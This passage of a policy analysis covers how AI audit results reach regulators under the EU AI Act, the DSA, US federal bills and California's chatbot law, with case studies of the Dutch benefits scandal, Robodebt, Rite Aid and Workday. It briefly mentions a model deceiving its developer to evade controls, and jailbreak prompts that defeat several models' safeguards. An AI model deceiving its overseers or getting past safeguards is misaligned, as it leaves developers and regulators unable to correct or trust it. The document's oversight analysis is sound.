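
Auditors usually deliver their report to the organisation that hired them, which is often the one they examined. A regulator may learn what the report contains only if the organisation has to publish it, send it to an authority, hand it over on request or report harm that a fault has caused. Staff, auditors and outside researchers can also disclose faults. The table gives an example of each route.

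| Route and example | Who sends what to whom | How soon | What the sender can withhold | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication: New York City's hiring law | The employer posts a summary of its bias audit for anyone to read | Before it uses the tool | Everything outside the required summary | Complain to the city |
| Automatic delivery: the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) | The platform sends its audit report to the European Commission and a national regulator | Without undue delay after the audit | Nothing, though it can cut confidential details from the public version | Investigate; the Commission can also fine the platform |
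| Disclosure on request: California's chatbot law | The operator sends its full child safety audit to the Attorney General | Within 30 business days of the request | Trade secrets and private details about individuals | Use the report in a lawsuit against the operator |
| Incident report: the EU AI Act | The provider reports a serious incident to a national authority | Within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | The Act provides for no redactions, but the authority must protect trade secrets | Order the provider to fix or withdraw the system |
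| Disclosure by staff: Illinois's frontier AI law | A safety employee reports a serious danger or violation to state or federal authorities | No deadline | Whatever the employee leaves out | Investigate; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
| Disclosure by the auditor: California's AB 2023, not enacted | The auditor would have sent its report to the Attorney General | Within 90 days of finishing the audit | The Attorney General would have kept the report confidential | Share it with prosecutors and approved researchers |
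| Disclosure by outside researchers: a 2025 proposal | A researcher sends a standard form to the developer and to others with the same flaw | Soon after finding the flaw | Details that would help attackers, until developers fix the flaw | Fix the flaw and warn users |

In the first four examples the company sends the information, so it can influence what the authority learns. The DSA limits this influence by requiring platforms to send regulators the complete report and their reasons for anything they cut from the public version. The Commission can then see whether a platform removed a security weakness or an embarrassing result. Illinois lets developers redact even the state's copy of their audits.

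### The routes in the EU AI Act

The AI Act does not require an auditor whom a company hires voluntarily to send its findings to an authority. Under Article 45, notified bodies must tell the national authority responsible for them when they refuse, restrict or withdraw a certificate. But most systems listed in Annex III, including benefit and hiring tools, never go to a notified body. For these systems, authorities depend mainly on four other articles.

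Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider of a high-risk system must report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
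- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

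An audit can trigger this reporting deadline. In the invented benefits case, the auditors found that the tool wrongly flagged claimants born abroad 2.9 times as often as other claimants. If that is unlawful discrimination, it counts as a serious incident, and the vendor would have 15 days after learning of it to report it. But the vendor is the first to judge whether the law was broken, so a vendor that disputes the audit may decide that it has nothing to report.

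Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority can examine a system itself, and the provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. The authority can get the source code only with a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. In the benefits case, the authority could read the records of past investigations without waiting weeks for the vendor to agree, as the audit firm had to.

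Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain the documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems if they need it for their work. This may not cover an audit that a company commissioned voluntarily. If the body can't tell from the documents whether someone's rights were violated, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. An equality body could do this if the vendor's technical file gave only the overall rate of wrongful flags, 4.3%, and no figures for each group.

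Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so an auditor or a campaign group could complain, although a confidentiality agreement might stop the auditor. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

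### The AI Office, and what applies now

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. According to Orrick, the 2026 Omnibus also made it the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI integrated into a very large platform or search engine. For example, the AI Office will generally supervise a hiring assistant that a company builds on its own model, but a national authority will supervise the same assistant if a start-up builds it on a model licensed from another company.

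The AI Office receives serious incident reports for the systems it supervises. It can demand information, inspect companies remotely or on site, and recover its costs when it establishes a violation. It also becomes responsible for these providers' conformity assessments, with some exceptions. One office can spot a fault that appears in several countries more easily than 27 national authorities can. But it could receive an incident report about a system whose assessment it was responsible for, and would then have a reason to play down any mistake in that assessment.

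Only some of these routes are open in December 2026:

- Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.
- The right to complain has applied since August 2026. People can use it against practices that the Act already bans, which since 2 December have included "nudifier" apps.
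- Incident reports, access to data and the powers of fundamental-rights bodies all depend on a system being high-risk. For most systems, they will therefore have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028.

### Federal proposals in the United States

No US federal agency is legally required to receive audits of advanced AI. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license auditors, receive their results and refer cases for prosecution. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also establish CAISI in law and add protections for whistleblowers.

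An authority that both licenses auditors and reads their reports could notice that one firm passes every client and threaten its licence. But Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over pollution auditors, and they still misreported. A referral also leaves the next step to a prosecutor, who may take months to decide while the model stays in use.

Under the draft's definition of a critical safety incident, regulators would get some warnings earlier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft does not require anyone to have been harmed, whereas the state laws the paper compares it with generally do. The theft of a model's parameters might therefore count before the thief had used them. But the draft omits cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which the state laws include.

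The main objection was that the draft would override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and incident reporting. The newsletter Policy Gradients reports that this version would still have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reporting.

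Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival bills have appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What happens with the results | Status on 4 December 2026 |
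|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Not enacted; Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government decides whether to approve a model before its release | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

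Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own staff would collect the evidence, which would remove the step at which findings most easily get lost. They would test models before companies used them internally and before public release. The government would have to hire people with scarce skills, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

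The MONITOR Act would also make findings hard to ignore, because a developer could not release its model until the government had decided. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an official who received a worrying report would have more discretion and no federal standard to compare it with. Under both acts, the government would rely on outside organisations, so who chose and paid them would matter.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

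### California's audits of chatbots for children

In 2026 California legislators considered two parallel bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user. The Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file on 30 August (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026), and the bill failed. The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, on 10 September. The law's definition of a companion chatbot probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

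In June, California's AB 2023 and SB 1119 both required yearly audits, with the reports sent confidentially to the Attorney General (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2023 (Wicks)*, 2026; California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The final text of SB 1119 gives the Attorney General much less than the June version did (CalMatters, 2026).

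| | Both bills in June 2026 | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year, starting within 180 days of new state regulations | First audit by January 2029, or before a later launch, then every two years |
| What the Attorney General receives | Every audit report | A summary within 30 business days; the full report only on request, "for cause" |
| What the public receives | A yearly report by the Attorney General on all the audits | A high-level summary on each operator's website within 90 days |
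| Researchers' access | Reports under confidentiality agreements, and anonymised data | None specified |

An operator must also commission an audit before making a major change to a chatbot if its own risk assessment shows an increased danger to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The American Innovators Network, a trade group, had argued that the bill would burden start-ups disproportionately.

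The Attorney General receives the operator's summary of the audit findings, although the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the law's author, announced that the findings themselves would be sent (*A Victory for Children*). The summary must cover the auditor's findings on safeguards, internal controls and any material breaches of the law. A responsible officer must confirm that it is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. An operator could describe a serious failure so mildly that the Attorney General sees no reason to request the full report.

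Reports from the public will also give the Attorney General grounds to request an audit. By January 2028 the office must set up a system through which the public can report problems with companion chatbots, and each operator must have its own reporting system from July 2027. If 50 parents describe the same failure and the operator left it out of its summary, the Attorney General has a good reason to ask for the audit. Operators have a strong reason to take such a request seriously, because the penalty for a negligent violation is up to $5,000 per affected child, or up to $500 million if it affected 100,000 children.

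The legislators may have removed the state's yearly public report partly because of its cost. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations expected the report to cost the Attorney General large sums each year (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Without it, nobody has to compare the audits, so a fault common to several chatbots could go unnoticed.

### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders often find faults that no auditor was looking for. In software security, they can usually report a weakness to the company through an established process, and the company may pay them for it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, argue that there is no comparable process for many AI flaws, including biased or dangerous answers. They propose three changes.

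The first is a standard report form. A researcher would record the system and version, the steps that reproduce the flaw, how serious and how common it is, whom it could harm, and which of the developer's policies it violates. The developer would not have to ask for basic facts, and anyone who collects reports could compare them. An engineer could act more easily on a report that a chatbot doubled the dose of a named drug in 14 of 50 attempts, with the prompts attached, than on a complaint that it "gives bad medical advice."

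The second change is a disclosure programme at each developer, with legal protection for researchers. The developer would publish rules for testing and promise not to sue researchers who follow them in good faith, or close their accounts. Auditors have reason to fear such responses, since Facebook disabled researchers' accounts in 2021. But the promise would bind only the developer. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a third party whose data the researcher had exposed could still sue.

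The third is a centre that passes reports to everyone affected. Many products run on the same few models, and a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. A researcher who told only one developer would leave the others exposed.

Developers could receive thousands of poor reports, many of them written by AI. The standard form would help, because staff could reject reports that lacked steps to reproduce the flaw. Malicious users could also claim to be researchers when caught. Clear rules would help with this, for example by forbidding testers to open other users' data.

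The proposal would help developers fix flaws, but regulators might not learn of them unless the centre also sent the most serious reports to an authority. California's law provides a more direct route for chatbots, since people will be able to report dangerous ones to the Attorney General without relying on the operator.

### Confidential or public reports

Companies argue that they and their auditors can be more candid in private. Companies volunteered for the UK data protection regulator's anonymised audits of recruitment tools, which gives this argument some support. Compulsory publication, as in New York City, can give employers a reason not to look for bias.

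Privacy removes the fear of bad publicity, but it doesn't by itself make auditors honest, because they still depend on the client, as they did in Gujarat.

Publication also lets outsiders check the auditors. Critics could find the gaps in EY's first DSA audit of Facebook because the report was public. Public reports can help even when a regulator does little, as the improvements after the face-analysis study suggest.

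To enforce rules, a regulator needs details that a company can reasonably keep from the public. A full description of how to bypass a chatbot's safeguards would help the regulator check the repair, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the chatbot. That risk justifies withholding the method from the public until the company has fixed the flaw, but not hiding that the flaw existed or how long the repair took.

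Who decides what to withhold is a harder problem. Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including whether the redactions were appropriate. The evaluator could publish its concerns freely, except for specified secrets such as a model's architecture or cost. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for work might hesitate to call a redaction unjustified.

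No study has compared confidential and public AI audits under otherwise similar rules, so the size of these effects is unknown. The DSA's approach seems the most defensible for now, since regulators receive the full report and the public receives a version with limited cuts. It would work better if the auditor sent the regulators' copy directly, as AB 2023 proposed, so that the company could not delay or soften it. Regulators would also need enough staff to read the reports.

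## How complaints and documented harms lead to audits and remedies

Regulators often learn about a harmful system from the people it harmed, not from an auditor. Parents, welfare recipients, shoppers and a job applicant raised the alarm in the four cases below. Two of the systems belonged to governments and two to companies.

| Case | Early warnings | Examination with legal powers | When the practice stopped | What the people affected received |
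|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's report on 232 families, August 2017 | Data protection authority: findings in July 2020, fine in December 2021 | The risk model stopped using nationality in October 2018 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim, from a separate scheme |
| Robodebt, Australia | Complaints from late 2016 | Ombudsman, April 2017; Royal Commission, July 2023 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, and compensation |
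| Rite Aid, US | Customers' complaints; a Reuters investigation, July 2020 | Federal Trade Commission, December 2023 | 2020 | No payment under the settlement |
| Workday, US | A rejected applicant's lawsuit, 2023 | Federal court, still undecided | Not stopped | Nothing so far |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It made many of them repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing receipt. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman described the effect on 232 families and recommended compensation. A lawyer at the tax office had already advised in March that the office had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Managers didn't follow the advice, and parliament learned of it only in 2020.

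The Dutch tax office used a risk model to help choose which applications officials would check. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the office had used applicants' nationality in the model without a lawful basis from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities. It should have deleted them in January 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable.

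The authority could demand internal records that parents could not get. Its report reached parliament in July 2020, and the finance ministry accepted the conclusions, according to a letter from the responsible minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Seventeen months after the report, the authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* reports that the authority set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach because the violations were so severe. In 2022 the authority imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. But a fine on a ministry only moves money within the state, and parents had to rely on a separate compensation scheme.

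No independent audit of the model appears to have been public while the tax office was using nationality as an input. An auditor with a list of the model's inputs would have seen nationality and could have asked for the legal basis for using it. To measure the harm, the auditor would have needed the share of each nationality that the model selected and the share of those selected who had committed fraud. An audit of the model alone would still have missed the ruinous repayments, which came from how the tax office applied the law after officials had checked an application.

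In August 2025 the authority asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against data protection law, according to the Ministerie van Financiën memo *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' March letter, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), shows that the tax office was still under closer supervision more than seven years after the model stopped using nationality.

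### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system spread the yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appeared to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

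Complaints about Australia's Robodebt scheme multiplied in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on it in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticised the scheme's poor communication and the burden it placed on people, but accepted that the debts were accurate based on the information the department held. The Ombudsman did not settle whether calculating debts by averaging income was lawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme.

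Other warnings also failed to stop the averaging. A government lawyer had advised in 2014 that it didn't fit the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on it, but the department didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from those rulings. The practice ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful.

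The government began refunding more than A$700 million in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal and that officials had misled the Ombudsman. In September 2025, almost nine years after the first wave of complaints, the government agreed to another A$475 million in compensation, partly because of evidence the Commission had uncovered.

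To catch the fault, an auditor could have drawn 200 debts at random, obtained the payslips and counted how many of the debts were not owed. The auditor would also have needed a lawyer to advise whether an average could prove a debt.

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and did not learn from data. Anyone who read the rule could have worked out its flaw by hand, but a flaw in a trained model may not be visible in its code. The case therefore offers little guidance on detecting bias in a model or on what happens after retraining. It is more useful for understanding how organisations behave, because an agency using any technology can automate an error across hundreds of thousands of cases, make each person prove it wrong, and ignore its own lawyers.

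### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain, put facial recognition in about 200 stores over roughly eight years, as Dastin reported for Reuters in *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores* (2020). Cameras compared customers with a database of suspected shoplifters and alerted staff to matches. The company dropped the system around the time of the Reuters investigation.

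The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took Rite Aid to court in December 2023. The complaint by the FTC (2023) describes thousands of false matches, including one that led staff to stop and search an 11-year-old girl. In another case, staff called the police on a Black woman whom the system had matched with a person they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy, before or after deploying it. An internal presentation had listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

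Customers complained to Rite Aid, and some said they suspected racial profiling. But the company didn't tell customers it used facial recognition and instructed staff to keep it secret, so customers were unlikely to know what had gone wrong. Staff were supposed to record whether each match was correct, but they recorded nothing in about two-thirds of cases between December 2019 and July 2020.

Rite Aid did have outside assessors, because a 2010 FTC order required an independent professional to assess its information security every two years. Those assessments covered how well the company protected personal data, not whether it accused the wrong people. An audit that could have caught the problem would have measured the rate of false matches by race and sex in Rite Aid's stores, with the photos the company used.

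Some errors could be found in the system's logs without any new test. During the same eight months, the system produced more than 2,000 alerts for people it had matched far away shortly before. One photo from a Bronx store triggered over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. An auditor could have established a minimum number of errors in an afternoon by searching the logs for matches too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in time.

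Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal court approved the terms on 23 February 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). According to Alder in The HIPAA Journal, the company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating.

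Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid had to:

- stop using facial recognition in its stores and online for five years;
- delete the customers' photos, and any models built from them, within 45 days;
- test any later biometric surveillance system before use and every year, in realistic conditions and for differences between groups;
- shut such a system down if it lacked good evidence of accuracy or could not remove a serious risk to customers;
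- confirm each complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30, stating whether the system had been wrong.

The FTC announced no payments to customers. Compensation would have been difficult because the company did not know who many of the people misidentified by the system were. Deleting the photos protected their privacy but also removed evidence that could have helped identify them.

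Rite Aid itself would have run the yearly tests. Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, called the order a baseline and wrote that future offenders should be ready to accept an independent assessor (Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*). Rite Aid had closed all its stores by October 2025, with more than three years left on the ban, so the testing rules were never applied to a new facial recognition system (Bacon (2025), in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

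### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them, according to Lada, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*. He sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

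The first legal obstacle was that Workday doesn't hire the applicants. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, since they may have delegated to it part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this first step as low.

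Workday has continued to contest the case, arguing in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from neutral practices that happen to disadvantage older people, according to HR Dive. In June the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

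More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, which could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that each employer decides which features to switch on. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

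The last argument shows that a rejection doesn't prove AI was involved, but it doesn't show that the features are harmless, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected. To learn whether a feature affects who is rejected, someone would have to compare rejection rates among all applicants, including those who were hired.

Workday had tested its tools for bias, but outsiders haven't seen the results. An audit could settle the age claim by comparing how often similarly qualified applicants over and under 40 advanced, with the feature on and off. According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained doesn't contain ages, so their expert did not analyse age. New York City's compulsory audits wouldn't have helped either, because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

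The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after the lawsuit began, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

### What four known cases cannot show

All four cases became public because something went badly wrong, or allegedly did. If an auditor finds a fault before launch and the developer fixes it, there is no lawsuit or news report. These cases can't show how often audits prevent harm, or how often a complaint leads to a quick correction without publicity. They also don't prove that an earlier audit would have worked. The Dutch tax office and the Australian government both carried on after receiving legal warnings, so they might have ignored an auditor as well.

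Cases also tend to involve harms that people notice, such as when staff accuse a shopper of theft. An applicant whom software ranks 400th may never suspect that anything happened, so regulators can't rely on complaints alone.

### A working procedure for a regulator

The cases suggest a sequence that a regulator could follow. Some of it rests on what happened in them and some is inference.

| Step | What the regulator does | Support from the cases |
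|---|---|---|
| 1. Log complaints by system | Records the organisation, decision, date and, if known, the tool and its version | Inference. Rite Aid's customers couldn't have named the tool, so staff would have to work it out |
| 2. Look for clusters | Compares complaints with the number of people the tool assesses | Partly supported. Rite Aid's logs contained obvious clusters, but the FTC described them only after the system had stopped |
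| 3. Demand records | Secures logs, inputs, earlier tests and legal advice where the law allows | Supported. The Dutch authority, the FTC and the Royal Commission all relied on internal records |
| 4. Commission a targeted audit | Has an auditor whom the company didn't choose test the suspected fault | Inference. None of the regulators is known to have done this while the system was running |
| 5. Order a correction or suspension | Sets a deadline, and stops the tool meanwhile if the harm is serious | Partly supported. The FTC's ban shows that the power exists, but Rite Aid had already stopped |
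| 6. Find and compensate those affected | Uses the logs to identify people instead of waiting for them to apply | Supported by the Robodebt refunds |
| 7. Re-test | Repeats the test that found the fault on the corrected system | Inference. The FTC ordered tests, but no case yet shows them working |

At the second step, a regulator needs a way to judge whether a cluster of complaints is due to chance. Suppose it usually gets four complaints a month about the invented benefits tool and then gets 12. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, a month with 12 or more should happen about once in 1,100 months, so the increase is a good reason to look closer. But a regulator that tracked 500 such tools would still get five or six false alarms a year, and a television report can also cause a surge. An alarm is therefore enough to justify requesting records but not imposing a penalty.

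A low number of complaints is even harder to interpret. New York City received few complaints about hiring tools partly because callers ended up at the wrong office. The EU AI Act gives people a right to complain, but they won't use it if they don't know that an AI system assessed them. A regulator could compensate by also checking a few systems at random each year.

The regulator should use the records to decide what the audit tests. For the benefits tool, 12 complaints from immigrants about stopped payments would be a reason to compare how often the tool wrongly flags people in different groups, which might take weeks. A general review of the agency's AI policies would take longer and might miss the fault. The regulator should also ask what happens after the tool produces its score, since much of the harm to Dutch parents happened at that stage.

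If a regulator suspends the tool, the agency may miss real fraud. The regulator could instead let the agency keep using the scores but forbid it to stop payments until an investigator has finished. This would protect honest claimants during the audit, and the agency would miss less fraud than under a full shutdown.

The sixth step should come before any order to delete data. In the benefits case, the logs identify the 8,500 people whom the tool flagged but who were not found to have committed fraud. The agency could write to them, repay what it owes and offer compensation for the delay. If it erased the logs first, each claimant would have to prove the mistake, as Robodebt's victims did.

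### Audit reports as evidence in court

An audit report can help either side in a lawsuit. An applicant must first get the report, but can then use a bad result to show that a tool treats groups differently, or that the company knew and did nothing. A company can use a good result to argue that it took reasonable care.

In the Workday case, the applicants asked for the company's bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Beeler (2025), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge handling disputes over evidence, set a timetable for arguments in May 2025. She ruled a year later, on 29 May 2026, and refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain why:

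- The tests were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company hadn't given the data to a regulator.
- Workday had told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests didn't oblige it to reveal them.
- Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' applicant data on demand, so it couldn't be made to hand the data over.

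Under Workday's contract, each customer owns its data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But when the applicants turned to the employers, some employers told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work out the problem together, but she ordered Workday to produce reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire and the reports could show what it knew about differences between groups.

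Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that legal privilege keeps the results confidential. This is sensible for companies but could leave the public with less evidence. Workday, for example, can tell buyers that it tests for bias without letting an applicant see what it found. Privilege also has a benefit, because a company that expected every test to be used against it might stop testing. The Rite Aid case gives companies a reason to test, because the FTC treated the failure to test as part of the offence, but Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on that theory.

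Compulsory audits avoid much of this problem. A company can hardly claim that a report is confidential legal advice if the law requires it to publish the report or send it to a regulator. Legislators could state explicitly that such reports are not confidential legal advice, and require vendors and employers to keep the data needed to repeat the audit. In the meantime, a US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, who could examine applicant data under a confidentiality order.

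A clean audit can also help keep a harmful system in use. Robodebt continued for more than two years after ministers began citing the Ombudsman's report, although the report had not settled the central legal question. Rite Aid could have passed every security assessment while its staff were searching innocent customers. A judge who sees only the word "compliant" might give an audit report too much weight.

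California's SB 813 handles this risk fairly well by making certain audits relevant in court but not decisive. A judge still has to establish whether the audit covered the version of the system that made the decision, the claimant's group and the harm the claimant suffered. For example, if the vendor retrained the benefits tool after an audit, that audit would be weak evidence about a payment the agency stopped after the retraining.
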